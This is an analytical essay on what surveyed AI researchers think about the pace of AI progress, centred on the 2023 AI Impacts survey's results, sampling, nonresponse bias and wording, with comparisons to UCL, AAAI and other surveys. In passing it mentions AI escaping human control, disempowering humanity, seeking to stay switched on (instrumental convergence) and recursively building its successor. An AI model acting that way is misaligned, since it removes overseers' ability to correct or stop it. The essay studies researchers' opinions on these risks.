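# What surveyed AI researchers think about speeding up or slowing AI progress

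## The 2023 AI Impacts survey: how it asked about pace and what researchers answered

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published work on artificial intelligence (AI). It asked about a quarter of them which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future of humanity. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group's results page, reports that 38.4% chose faster progress, 34.7% chose slower progress and 26.9% chose the current speed. The lead of "faster" over "slower" is small enough to be due to chance, and the median answer is the current speed.

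### The survey and its sample

AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, California, says its purpose is to answer "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence" (AI Impacts, 2024). Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, both times with authors from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts mostly asked them for forecasts, such as the year when a machine will be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller, or do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker. Grace and her co-authors call the last of these high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2022, 738 people responded. For 2023, AI Impacts kept nearly all the old questions, added some new ones and invited authors from four more venues.

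*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that first reported the results, lists what had happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and then the stronger model GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic had brought out rivals. Governments in the US, the UK and the EU had begun to work on regulation. Two public letters about AI risk, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety, had gathered many signatures. The year by which researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance had also moved, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. So when AI Impacts asked people to compare other speeds with the "current speed", that speed was already faster than many of them had expected.

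AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these roughly 21,800 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Responses came from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses.

In a pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It also sent at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

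To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly chose which questions each respondent saw, so most questions reached only a fraction of the sample. This is the main reason some questions have few answers. Critics have sometimes assumed that people skipped those questions, but on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

### The question and the answers

AI Impacts asked researchers, "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make you ..." It told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Respondents could pick one of five speeds or "other".

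| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

AI Impacts published the percentages, and the head counts are reconstructed from them. AI Impacts gives the number of responses as 675, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left out 29 answers of "other", according to the revised version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025). The percentages fit the remaining 646 people exactly but do not fit 675, since no whole number of people out of 675 rounds to 4.8%.

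How much of the lead for "faster" could be luck? With 646 answers, a share $p_f$ for faster and a share $p_s$ for slower, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_f + p_s - (p_f - p_s)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.384 + 0.347 - 0.037^2}{646}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points (3.3 if one uses 675). The gap itself is 3.7 points, which is 24 people. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of slower to about 10 points in favour of faster. Nobody should report this result as researchers wanting AI to speed up, or as researchers wanting it to slow down.

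About 65% of respondents chose the current speed or something faster, so a majority did not want a slowdown, but about 62% chose the current speed or something slower, so a majority also did not want a speed-up. Reporting only one of these majorities is misleading, and it is easy to do by accident because respondents who chose the current speed count toward both.

More researchers chose "much faster" (101) than "much slower" (31), a gap of 10.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is far too large to be due to chance. But "somewhat slower" led "somewhat faster" by 7.1 points, about two and a half standard errors. So most researchers who want slower progress want it only somewhat slower, while four in ten of those who want faster progress want it much faster. As a result, scoring the five answers from −2 to +2 gives a mean of 0.15, a slight lean towards faster that is about three standard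 errors above zero. That lean depends on treating the step from "somewhat" to "much" as equal to the step from "current" to "somewhat", which nothing in the question justifies. The median doesn't need this assumption. It is the current speed, and sampling error is far too small to change that, because neither the faster nor the slower answers add up to even 40%.

Grace and colleagues interpret the table cautiously, writing that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better and that large departures from the current speed were less popular. They break down the forecasts and some of the risk answers by region and by work in industry or academia, but not the pace answers. They have put the anonymised responses online, so others could break those down too. When AI Impacts announced the survey's findings, it highlighted six results, and the answers on pace were not among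 them.

### The people who did not answer

Nonresponse bias is a bigger problem than sampling error. It arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from the people who don't. Randomly choosing which respondents got the pace question doesn't correct for it, because those chosen share whatever slant the full group of 2,778 respondents has.

For every researcher who answered, between five and six did not, which makes some results fragile. If nonrespondents favoured "slower" over "faster" by just 0.7 of a percentage point, the overall lead for "faster" would disappear. The median is much sturdier, because "slower" would win a majority of everyone AI Impacts reached only if about 53% of nonrespondents favoured it, compared with 35% of respondents. The three-to-one ratio of "much faster" to "much slower" is less sturdy than the median but sturdier than the lead for "faster".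 To cancel it, nonrespondents would have to prefer "much slower" by about two points, whereas respondents preferred "much faster" by eleven.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and her co-authors cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and larger mailings had lower rates, which suggests a rate of about 10% for a list of 20,000. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace adds that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a similar survey of AI researchers. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job well, but not that the 85% who didn't respond hold the same views as those who did.

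Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and researchers in Asia at 84%. Grace and colleagues mostly found little association between such traits and beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. They also point out that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have made up much of the sample.

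These are sensible checks, but they concern forecasts and risk. Grace's main argument in the FAQ, also about risk, is that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar doesn't change if one excludes everyone who had thought at least moderately about the social effects of such machines. No one has published an equivalent test for pace. Comparing demographics also cannot detect the most worrying case, in which two researchers of the same age, employer and country hold opposite views on the speed of AI, and one deletes the email because of that view.

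The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people little to object to, though it also named the researchers running the survey and linked to earlier surveys. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of these left without answering anything. Even if all 492 left because they objected to the questions, they are few compared with the roughly 15,000 who never opened it. Most of those people were probably just busy, but any serious nonresponse bias would have to come from them, and they are the group we know least about.

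In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She guesses that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard", and the citation figures partly support her guess about junior people. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the conferences on AI ethics. Other critics point to the group's funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat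 to human existence. AI Impacts replies that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

Most of this criticism is about the extinction questions, but it also matters for pace. A researcher who drops out over those questions gives no answer on pace either, and may well be less inclined to slow AI progress. Two remarks in the FAQ also suggest that respondents may favor slowing AI more than non-respondents do. Grace thinks that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. And in the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Of the twelve who replied, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI.

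If that pattern is general, the survey overcounts "slower" answers. But twelve people are very few, and the survey could also be skewed the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Those researchers might also be the ones who want faster progress. The absence of the ethics researchers Mitchell described could skew the results the same way. AI Impacts concedes that nonresponse bias is "hard to eliminate" and suggests measuring it better by paying some researchers much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ, which would be well worth doing for the question about pace.

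### What the wording measures

Even with a perfect sample, the answers would apply only to a narrow question, largely because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. People often oppose a slowdown because they expect a rival company or country to take the lead, and the instruction set that concern aside. A researcher could therefore choose "somewhat slower" and also oppose a slowdown by one country alone, without contradiction.

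Because of the same instruction, none of the five speeds fits someone who wants slower work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) but faster work on AI for medicine. Respondents could choose "Other", but AI Impacts left the 29 people who did out of the percentages.

"Current speed" meant the speed of October 2023, and respondents had to decide for themselves what that was. Most had seen their own areas speed up, with 60% saying progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and 17% saying it had been faster in the first. If progress is accelerating, "current speed" could mean either holding the 2023 rate steady or letting it keep rising as before, and the two readings imply quite different amounts of progress by 2028. Under either reading, a person who chose the current speed in 2023 was not endorsing whatever speed AI had reached by 2026.

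The question also covered only the next five years, so it separates researchers by their views on that period rather than by how cautious they are overall. A researcher who thinks dangerous systems are decades away could want faster progress until 2028 and great caution later. Another could want a slowdown now, to give institutions time to prepare, and no limit after that.

Most importantly, AI Impacts asked about optimism, not about support for a law, a treaty or a pause. A respondent could feel that slower progress would be better for humanity and still think that any regulation meant to slow it would fail or do harm. Someone content with the current speed could also want governments to have the power to stop a training run. The answers also do not show how much respondents care about the speed, so a researcher who thinks it hardly matters counts the same as one who thinks everything depends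 on it.

Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the pace question, so we don't know how much different wording would have changed the answers. For several other topics, AI Impacts gave different people different versions of a question, and sometimes found that the wording had a large effect on the answers (a framing effect). Respondents who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who named a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The split on pace might have been different if the question had left out the instruction about all projects, or had asked which speed governments should aim for, and a change of a few points would be enough to put "slower" ahead.

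The scale, finally, stops at "much slower". A researcher who thought that AI development should halt altogether had to choose between that and "other".

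## What the same survey found about risk

The survey's median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or certain other outcomes. Individual guesses varied widely, and many of the researchers who gave them expect AI to do more good than harm. According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

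### Five long-run outcomes

Nearly every respondent answered a question about how AI will turn out in the long run. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that HLMI (machines that beat human workers at every task) will exist at some point. Respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity. AI Impacts received 2,704 answers:

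| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The median and mean columns differ so much because the answers are lopsided, with many small numbers and a few very large ones. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, but the mean is 16%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last researcher lowered their answer from 62% to 12%, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay at 5%. So the median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are.

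The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome has been 5% in every round since 2016. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

Many respondents saw a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so sorting them into optimists and pessimists doesn't work very well. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns to misunderstandings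 of AI research, either "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

Seniority made little difference. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field. So even if Margaret Mitchell is right that such surveys attract junior people, that would not explain much of this result.

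### Three questions about extinction

The survey also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | 2022 result |
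|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |

Respondents gave the second row a higher median and mean than the first, but its probability can't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap in means is 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2. The 2022 answers also differ in the same direction. People often judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

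The means also seem inconsistent with the answers on the five outcomes. Mostly the same people gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes and between 14% and 19% to extinction or disempowerment, even though the first question assumed that HLMI would exist, which should if anything raise the risk. Perhaps respondents gave less to the last option because they had to divide 100% among five, or perhaps some would call disempowerment only "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues describe the answers as "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but overstates how well the means agree.

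The survey's most quoted finding is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This range combines four results, which were 38% for "extremely bad" outcomes, 41% for the question with the 100-year limit, 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. Grace and colleagues sometimes write "greater than" 10%, but this must be a slip. The median answer on control was exactly 10%, so at most half of those respondents can have gone above it.

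About half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more when the question was about losing control of AI, and somewhat fewer did when it was worded in other ways. People sometimes turn this into "half of AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction", which is badly wrong, because a person who says 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. On the five-outcome question, only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more.

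Even "a 5% chance of extinction" overstates the result, because the figure also covers outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose power over their future. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses. She says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other dangers.

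### Nearer-term worries and safety research

AI Impacts also gave 1,345 respondents a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were mostly about people misusing AI:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
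| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by how much concern respondents thought they deserved. The scenario closest to the extinction questions, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals, came seventh. Respondents may still have thought it would be as bad as the scenarios ranked above it, or worse, because the answers don't show whether a scenario caused concern because it was likely or because it would be terrible. The high score for false information is unsurprising, since deepfakes were already common in 2023.

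Respondents came closest to agreeing on safety research. Of 1,329 people, 36% said society should prioritise it more than it does and 34% said much more, while 8% wanted less. The share who wanted more was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, and gave policy research on spreading the benefits of AI as one example. It also didn't ask what should get less attention in return.

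Support was much weaker when respondents compared one safety problem with other work. AI Impacts showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

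### Whether the estimates deserve trust

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He also objected that some questions assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about five outcomes does assume this, but the three about extinction do not. Tim van Erven complained that the survey never specifies how extinction would happen. One of the three extinction questions partly specifies a mechanism, and it got the highest estimates.

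Newer estimates have drawn the same complaint. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them.

The survey itself contains good evidence against its forecasts. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

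Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains this 69-year gap, which was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. It could come from how the questions were framed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation feel further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

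The dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. But AI Impacts treated both questions the same way, so the analysis is unlikely to account for much of the gap.

Estimates of small risks may be even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, who asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, gave answers almost a million times lower than the rest. Karger's team also asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100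 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts.

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They say that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that framing effects this large suggest even the combined answers are "not an accurate guide". They still think researchers' guesses are worth having, because researchers know the technology well and the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace adds that someone who really meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that any policy on AI rests on guesses about the future.

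Her point about worried researchers is the strongest, because it doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, subject to the doubts about who responded. The argument from averaging is weaker, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but a question's framing pushes all the answers to it in the same direction. A larger sample doesn't fix that, so there is little reason to think the true risk is near 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

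### How risk bears on pace

Nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers who want slower AI progress are the ones who fear extinction. Grace and colleagues report the answers on risk and on pace separately, and don't say how the two relate. Checking would not be hard, since the responses are public and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analysing them in December 2024. About 650 people answered both the pace question and the question about five outcomes, which is enough to detect a gap of about nine percentage points between the "faster" and "slower" groups in the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

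In the published totals, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and only 34.7% wanted slower progress, so at least 23% must have seen that much risk without choosing "slower". By the same arithmetic, at least half of those who wanted more priority for safety research did not choose "slower". The totals don't show whether the people in these groups chose the current speed or something faster.

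In principle a person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine which speed they should prefer. What matters is how much the speed changes the risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is $r_f$ with faster progress and $r_s$ with slower progress. Let $V$ be the value of a future without catastrophe and $B$ the extra benefit of getting there faster. Faster progress then has the higher expected value if

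$$(1 - r_f)\,B > (r_f - r_s)\,V$$

AI Impacts asked about the overall level of risk, but not about how much the speed of progress changes it. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% at either speed should want faster progress if it brings any benefit. One who thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should want faster progress only if the benefit is worth more than about 1.1% of $V$. For a researcher who thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 1% to zero, the threshold is about 1.0%. The last two researchers face almost the same choice, although one sees ten times as much risk.

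The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He is writing about what mathematicians could contribute to AI safety, but the same calculation applies to a slowdown. Anyone who thinks slower progress would reduce the risk by even that much would need to expect a large benefit from faster progress to prefer it.

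AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to explain their choice of speed, so the survey can only suggest possible reasons. A researcher who sees a 10% risk might want faster progress because they expect AI to cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, or to help prevent other disasters such as pandemics. They might also think that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, or that the danger is too distant for the next five years to matter much. Wanting to beat a rival country shouldn't be a reason, because the pace question ruled it out, though some respondents may have overlooked that.

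A researcher who sees almost no risk of extinction might still want slower progress because of the scenarios in the table above. Courts, schools and election officials may need time to adapt to convincing fake video, and workers may need time to find new jobs. On average, respondents considered "on balance bad" outcomes twice as likely as extremely bad ones, and a slowdown might help with those less severe outcomes too. A researcher could also worry that it will be too late to slow down later. AI Impacts asked 299 people about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 53% gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. Someone who finds it plausible might want to use the years before such a speedup to prepare, even if they expect humanity to survive either way.

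## Other surveys of AI researchers, 2022 to 2026

Several other groups have asked AI researchers about the speed of AI development, and their results seem more cautious than those of AI Impacts. In the largest of these surveys, run by a team at University College London (UCL) in 2024, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. The questions and samples differ too much for these figures to show whether opinion has changed, even though the later survey appears to show more opposition to speed.

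### Developing AI "as quickly as possible"

The London results first appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team's later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), describes how it found its respondents. The team took papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four fields of computer science, listed their 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment. The survey was open for a month from 20 June 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. This pool is wider than that of AI Impacts, which drew only on six leading venues. The UCL pool includes engineers who only apply AI and social scientists who study it.

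According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed. The remaining three in ten or so took neither side. With some 4,000 answers, the standard error of the 11-point gap is about 1.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Nonresponse might explain the lead for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. That fits the 4% that AI Impacts quotes. For every researcher in the results, about 22 others were emailed but are not included. If those others leaned towards maximum speed by half a percentage point, the lead for caution would disappear.

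Rejecting "as quickly as possible" is also a much weaker position than wanting a slowdown. Someone who is happy with the present speed should disagree with the statement, as should someone who wants slightly faster progress with more testing. The 29% who agreed are more striking because they endorsed maximum speed without conditions. But some of them may have agreed only because people tend to agree with survey statements, and a few might also have agreed that "AI development should slow down".

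At least two thirds of the respondents who rejected maximum speed must have thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, since 87% of all respondents thought so. Tech Brew reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, though the team did not define it. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed).

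So the group that was keener on faster AI progress was also more worried about catastrophe. Different people within the group may hold these two views, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that fear of AI and a wish to slow it down always go together. Perhaps people who expect very powerful AI expect it to do both more good and more harm.

### The 3% who worry most about extinction

The London team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting them by hand after an attempt with software failed. The team settled on 51 categories and put each answer in up to three.

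Only 3.4% of answers, or about 126, fell under existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were all more common. The speed of AI development was the worry in 1.6% of answers, and a possible stall or pause in progress was the worry in 1.0%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and they object to how AI Impacts asked about it. They say asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think the question reveals little about how uncertain and divided researchers are, and doesn't let them describe the risks in their own terms.

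The first of these objections is strong, and Grace and her co-authors largely accept it. The objection about hidden disagreement is weaker, because AI Impacts published the distribution of the estimates, which shows how widely they vary. Asking people for only one worry also hides a lot, because it doesn't record what they would have put second.

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is the probability of extinction that a typical respondent gave. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. Many of AI Impacts' respondents must have held a similar view, since false information topped their list of concerns. The two surveys roughly agree on what worries researchers most.

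The surveys also grouped risks differently. AI Impacts asked about extinction together with permanent disempowerment, while the London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The three add up to at most 8.4%. Some people who answered with malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered plagues. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people worried about controlling advanced AI.

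Even on a generous count, fewer than one in ten researchers named loss of control or extinction as their main worry. This is good evidence that the field is not preoccupied with extinction, but it does not count against the finding that many researchers think extinction is a real possibility. Someone would have to ask the same people both questions to see how the two results fit together.

Similar confusion followed a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues. In the survey, 36% of language researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Improve the News' *Survey* reported that 36% "fear" such a catastrophe.

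### Other goals, and a reported majority for slowing down

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scholarly society. AAAI (2025), a study of the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, includes a survey of the society's community. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the results on any one topic may come from far fewer than 475 people. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning.

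O'Donovan and colleagues report that, given a choice between two goals, 77% of the survey's respondents prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This choice is more about direction than speed, since a person could want safe and useful systems as fast as possible. The first option is also hard to reject, because few people would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Still, the result suggests that most of these researchers don't see a race to AGI as the point of their work.

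In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear fast progress with current methods. But the answers date from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced so much since then that some respondents have probably changed their minds.

On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The survey's design could not be examined, so it is unclear who ran it, whom they invited, how many answered, and exactly what they asked. It probably isn't a new round of the AI Impacts survey, because AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists rounds for 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but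 none for 2026.

Until the wording and the sample are known, this figure deserves much less weight than the London or AI Impacts results. "Slowing or stopping" combines two very different positions, and a majority might consist almost entirely of people who want a modest slowdown, perhaps only if every country takes part.

### Why researchers disagree

One possible explanation is that some researchers know less about the arguments for worrying. Severin Field tested this in a survey published in 2025. He invited 1,090 AI experts, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar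 with such ideas.

Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried may be more likely to read about them, while people who find the subject silly have little reason to. The AI Impacts data also count against the idea that ignorance alone explains low concern, because the median risk estimate stays the same without the respondents who had thought more about the subject. Both findings could be right, since people can think about the subject without knowing the safety literature.

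Many individual researchers also have mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Such people have to choose one side when asked about speed, and small changes in wording could easily change their answers.

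Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as an AI system designing a better one, which then designs a still better one, and so on. He says the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but today's AI makes it seem plausible and companies are starting to pursue it. In 2025, Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about recursive self-improvement, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

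The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to 80% of AI researchers, because the 25 interviewees were not chosen at random. The interviews are more useful for showing where researchers disagree. They largely agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but disagreed on how soon and on what to do about it. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Almost all of the 25 favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI developers may not cross.

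How fast self-improvement would go depends largely on which parts of research AI can speed up. Suppose that designing the next AI system takes 12 months, and that each new system halves the time needed to design its successor. Five generations then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or just under two years in total, and progress keeps getting faster. Now suppose that each generation also needs three months of training and testing that AI can't shorten. The same five generations then take more than three years, and there can never be more than four generations in a year. Researchers who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how long training and testing must take.

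The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions bottlenecks of this kind, such as the long time it can take to find out whether a change to an algorithm has made a model better. The report also describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from different expectations about what AI will be able to do.

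If AI is speeding up its own development, that affects how to interpret any question about pace. Progress would keep getting faster unless someone held it back, so a researcher who likes today's pace might need to support some kind of limit to keep it.

Conitzer uses game theory to analyse whether one party should start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. AI Impacts left this complication out of its question about pace, but rivalry is hard to avoid in practice and is the main concern of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies.

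### Why the results don't form a trend

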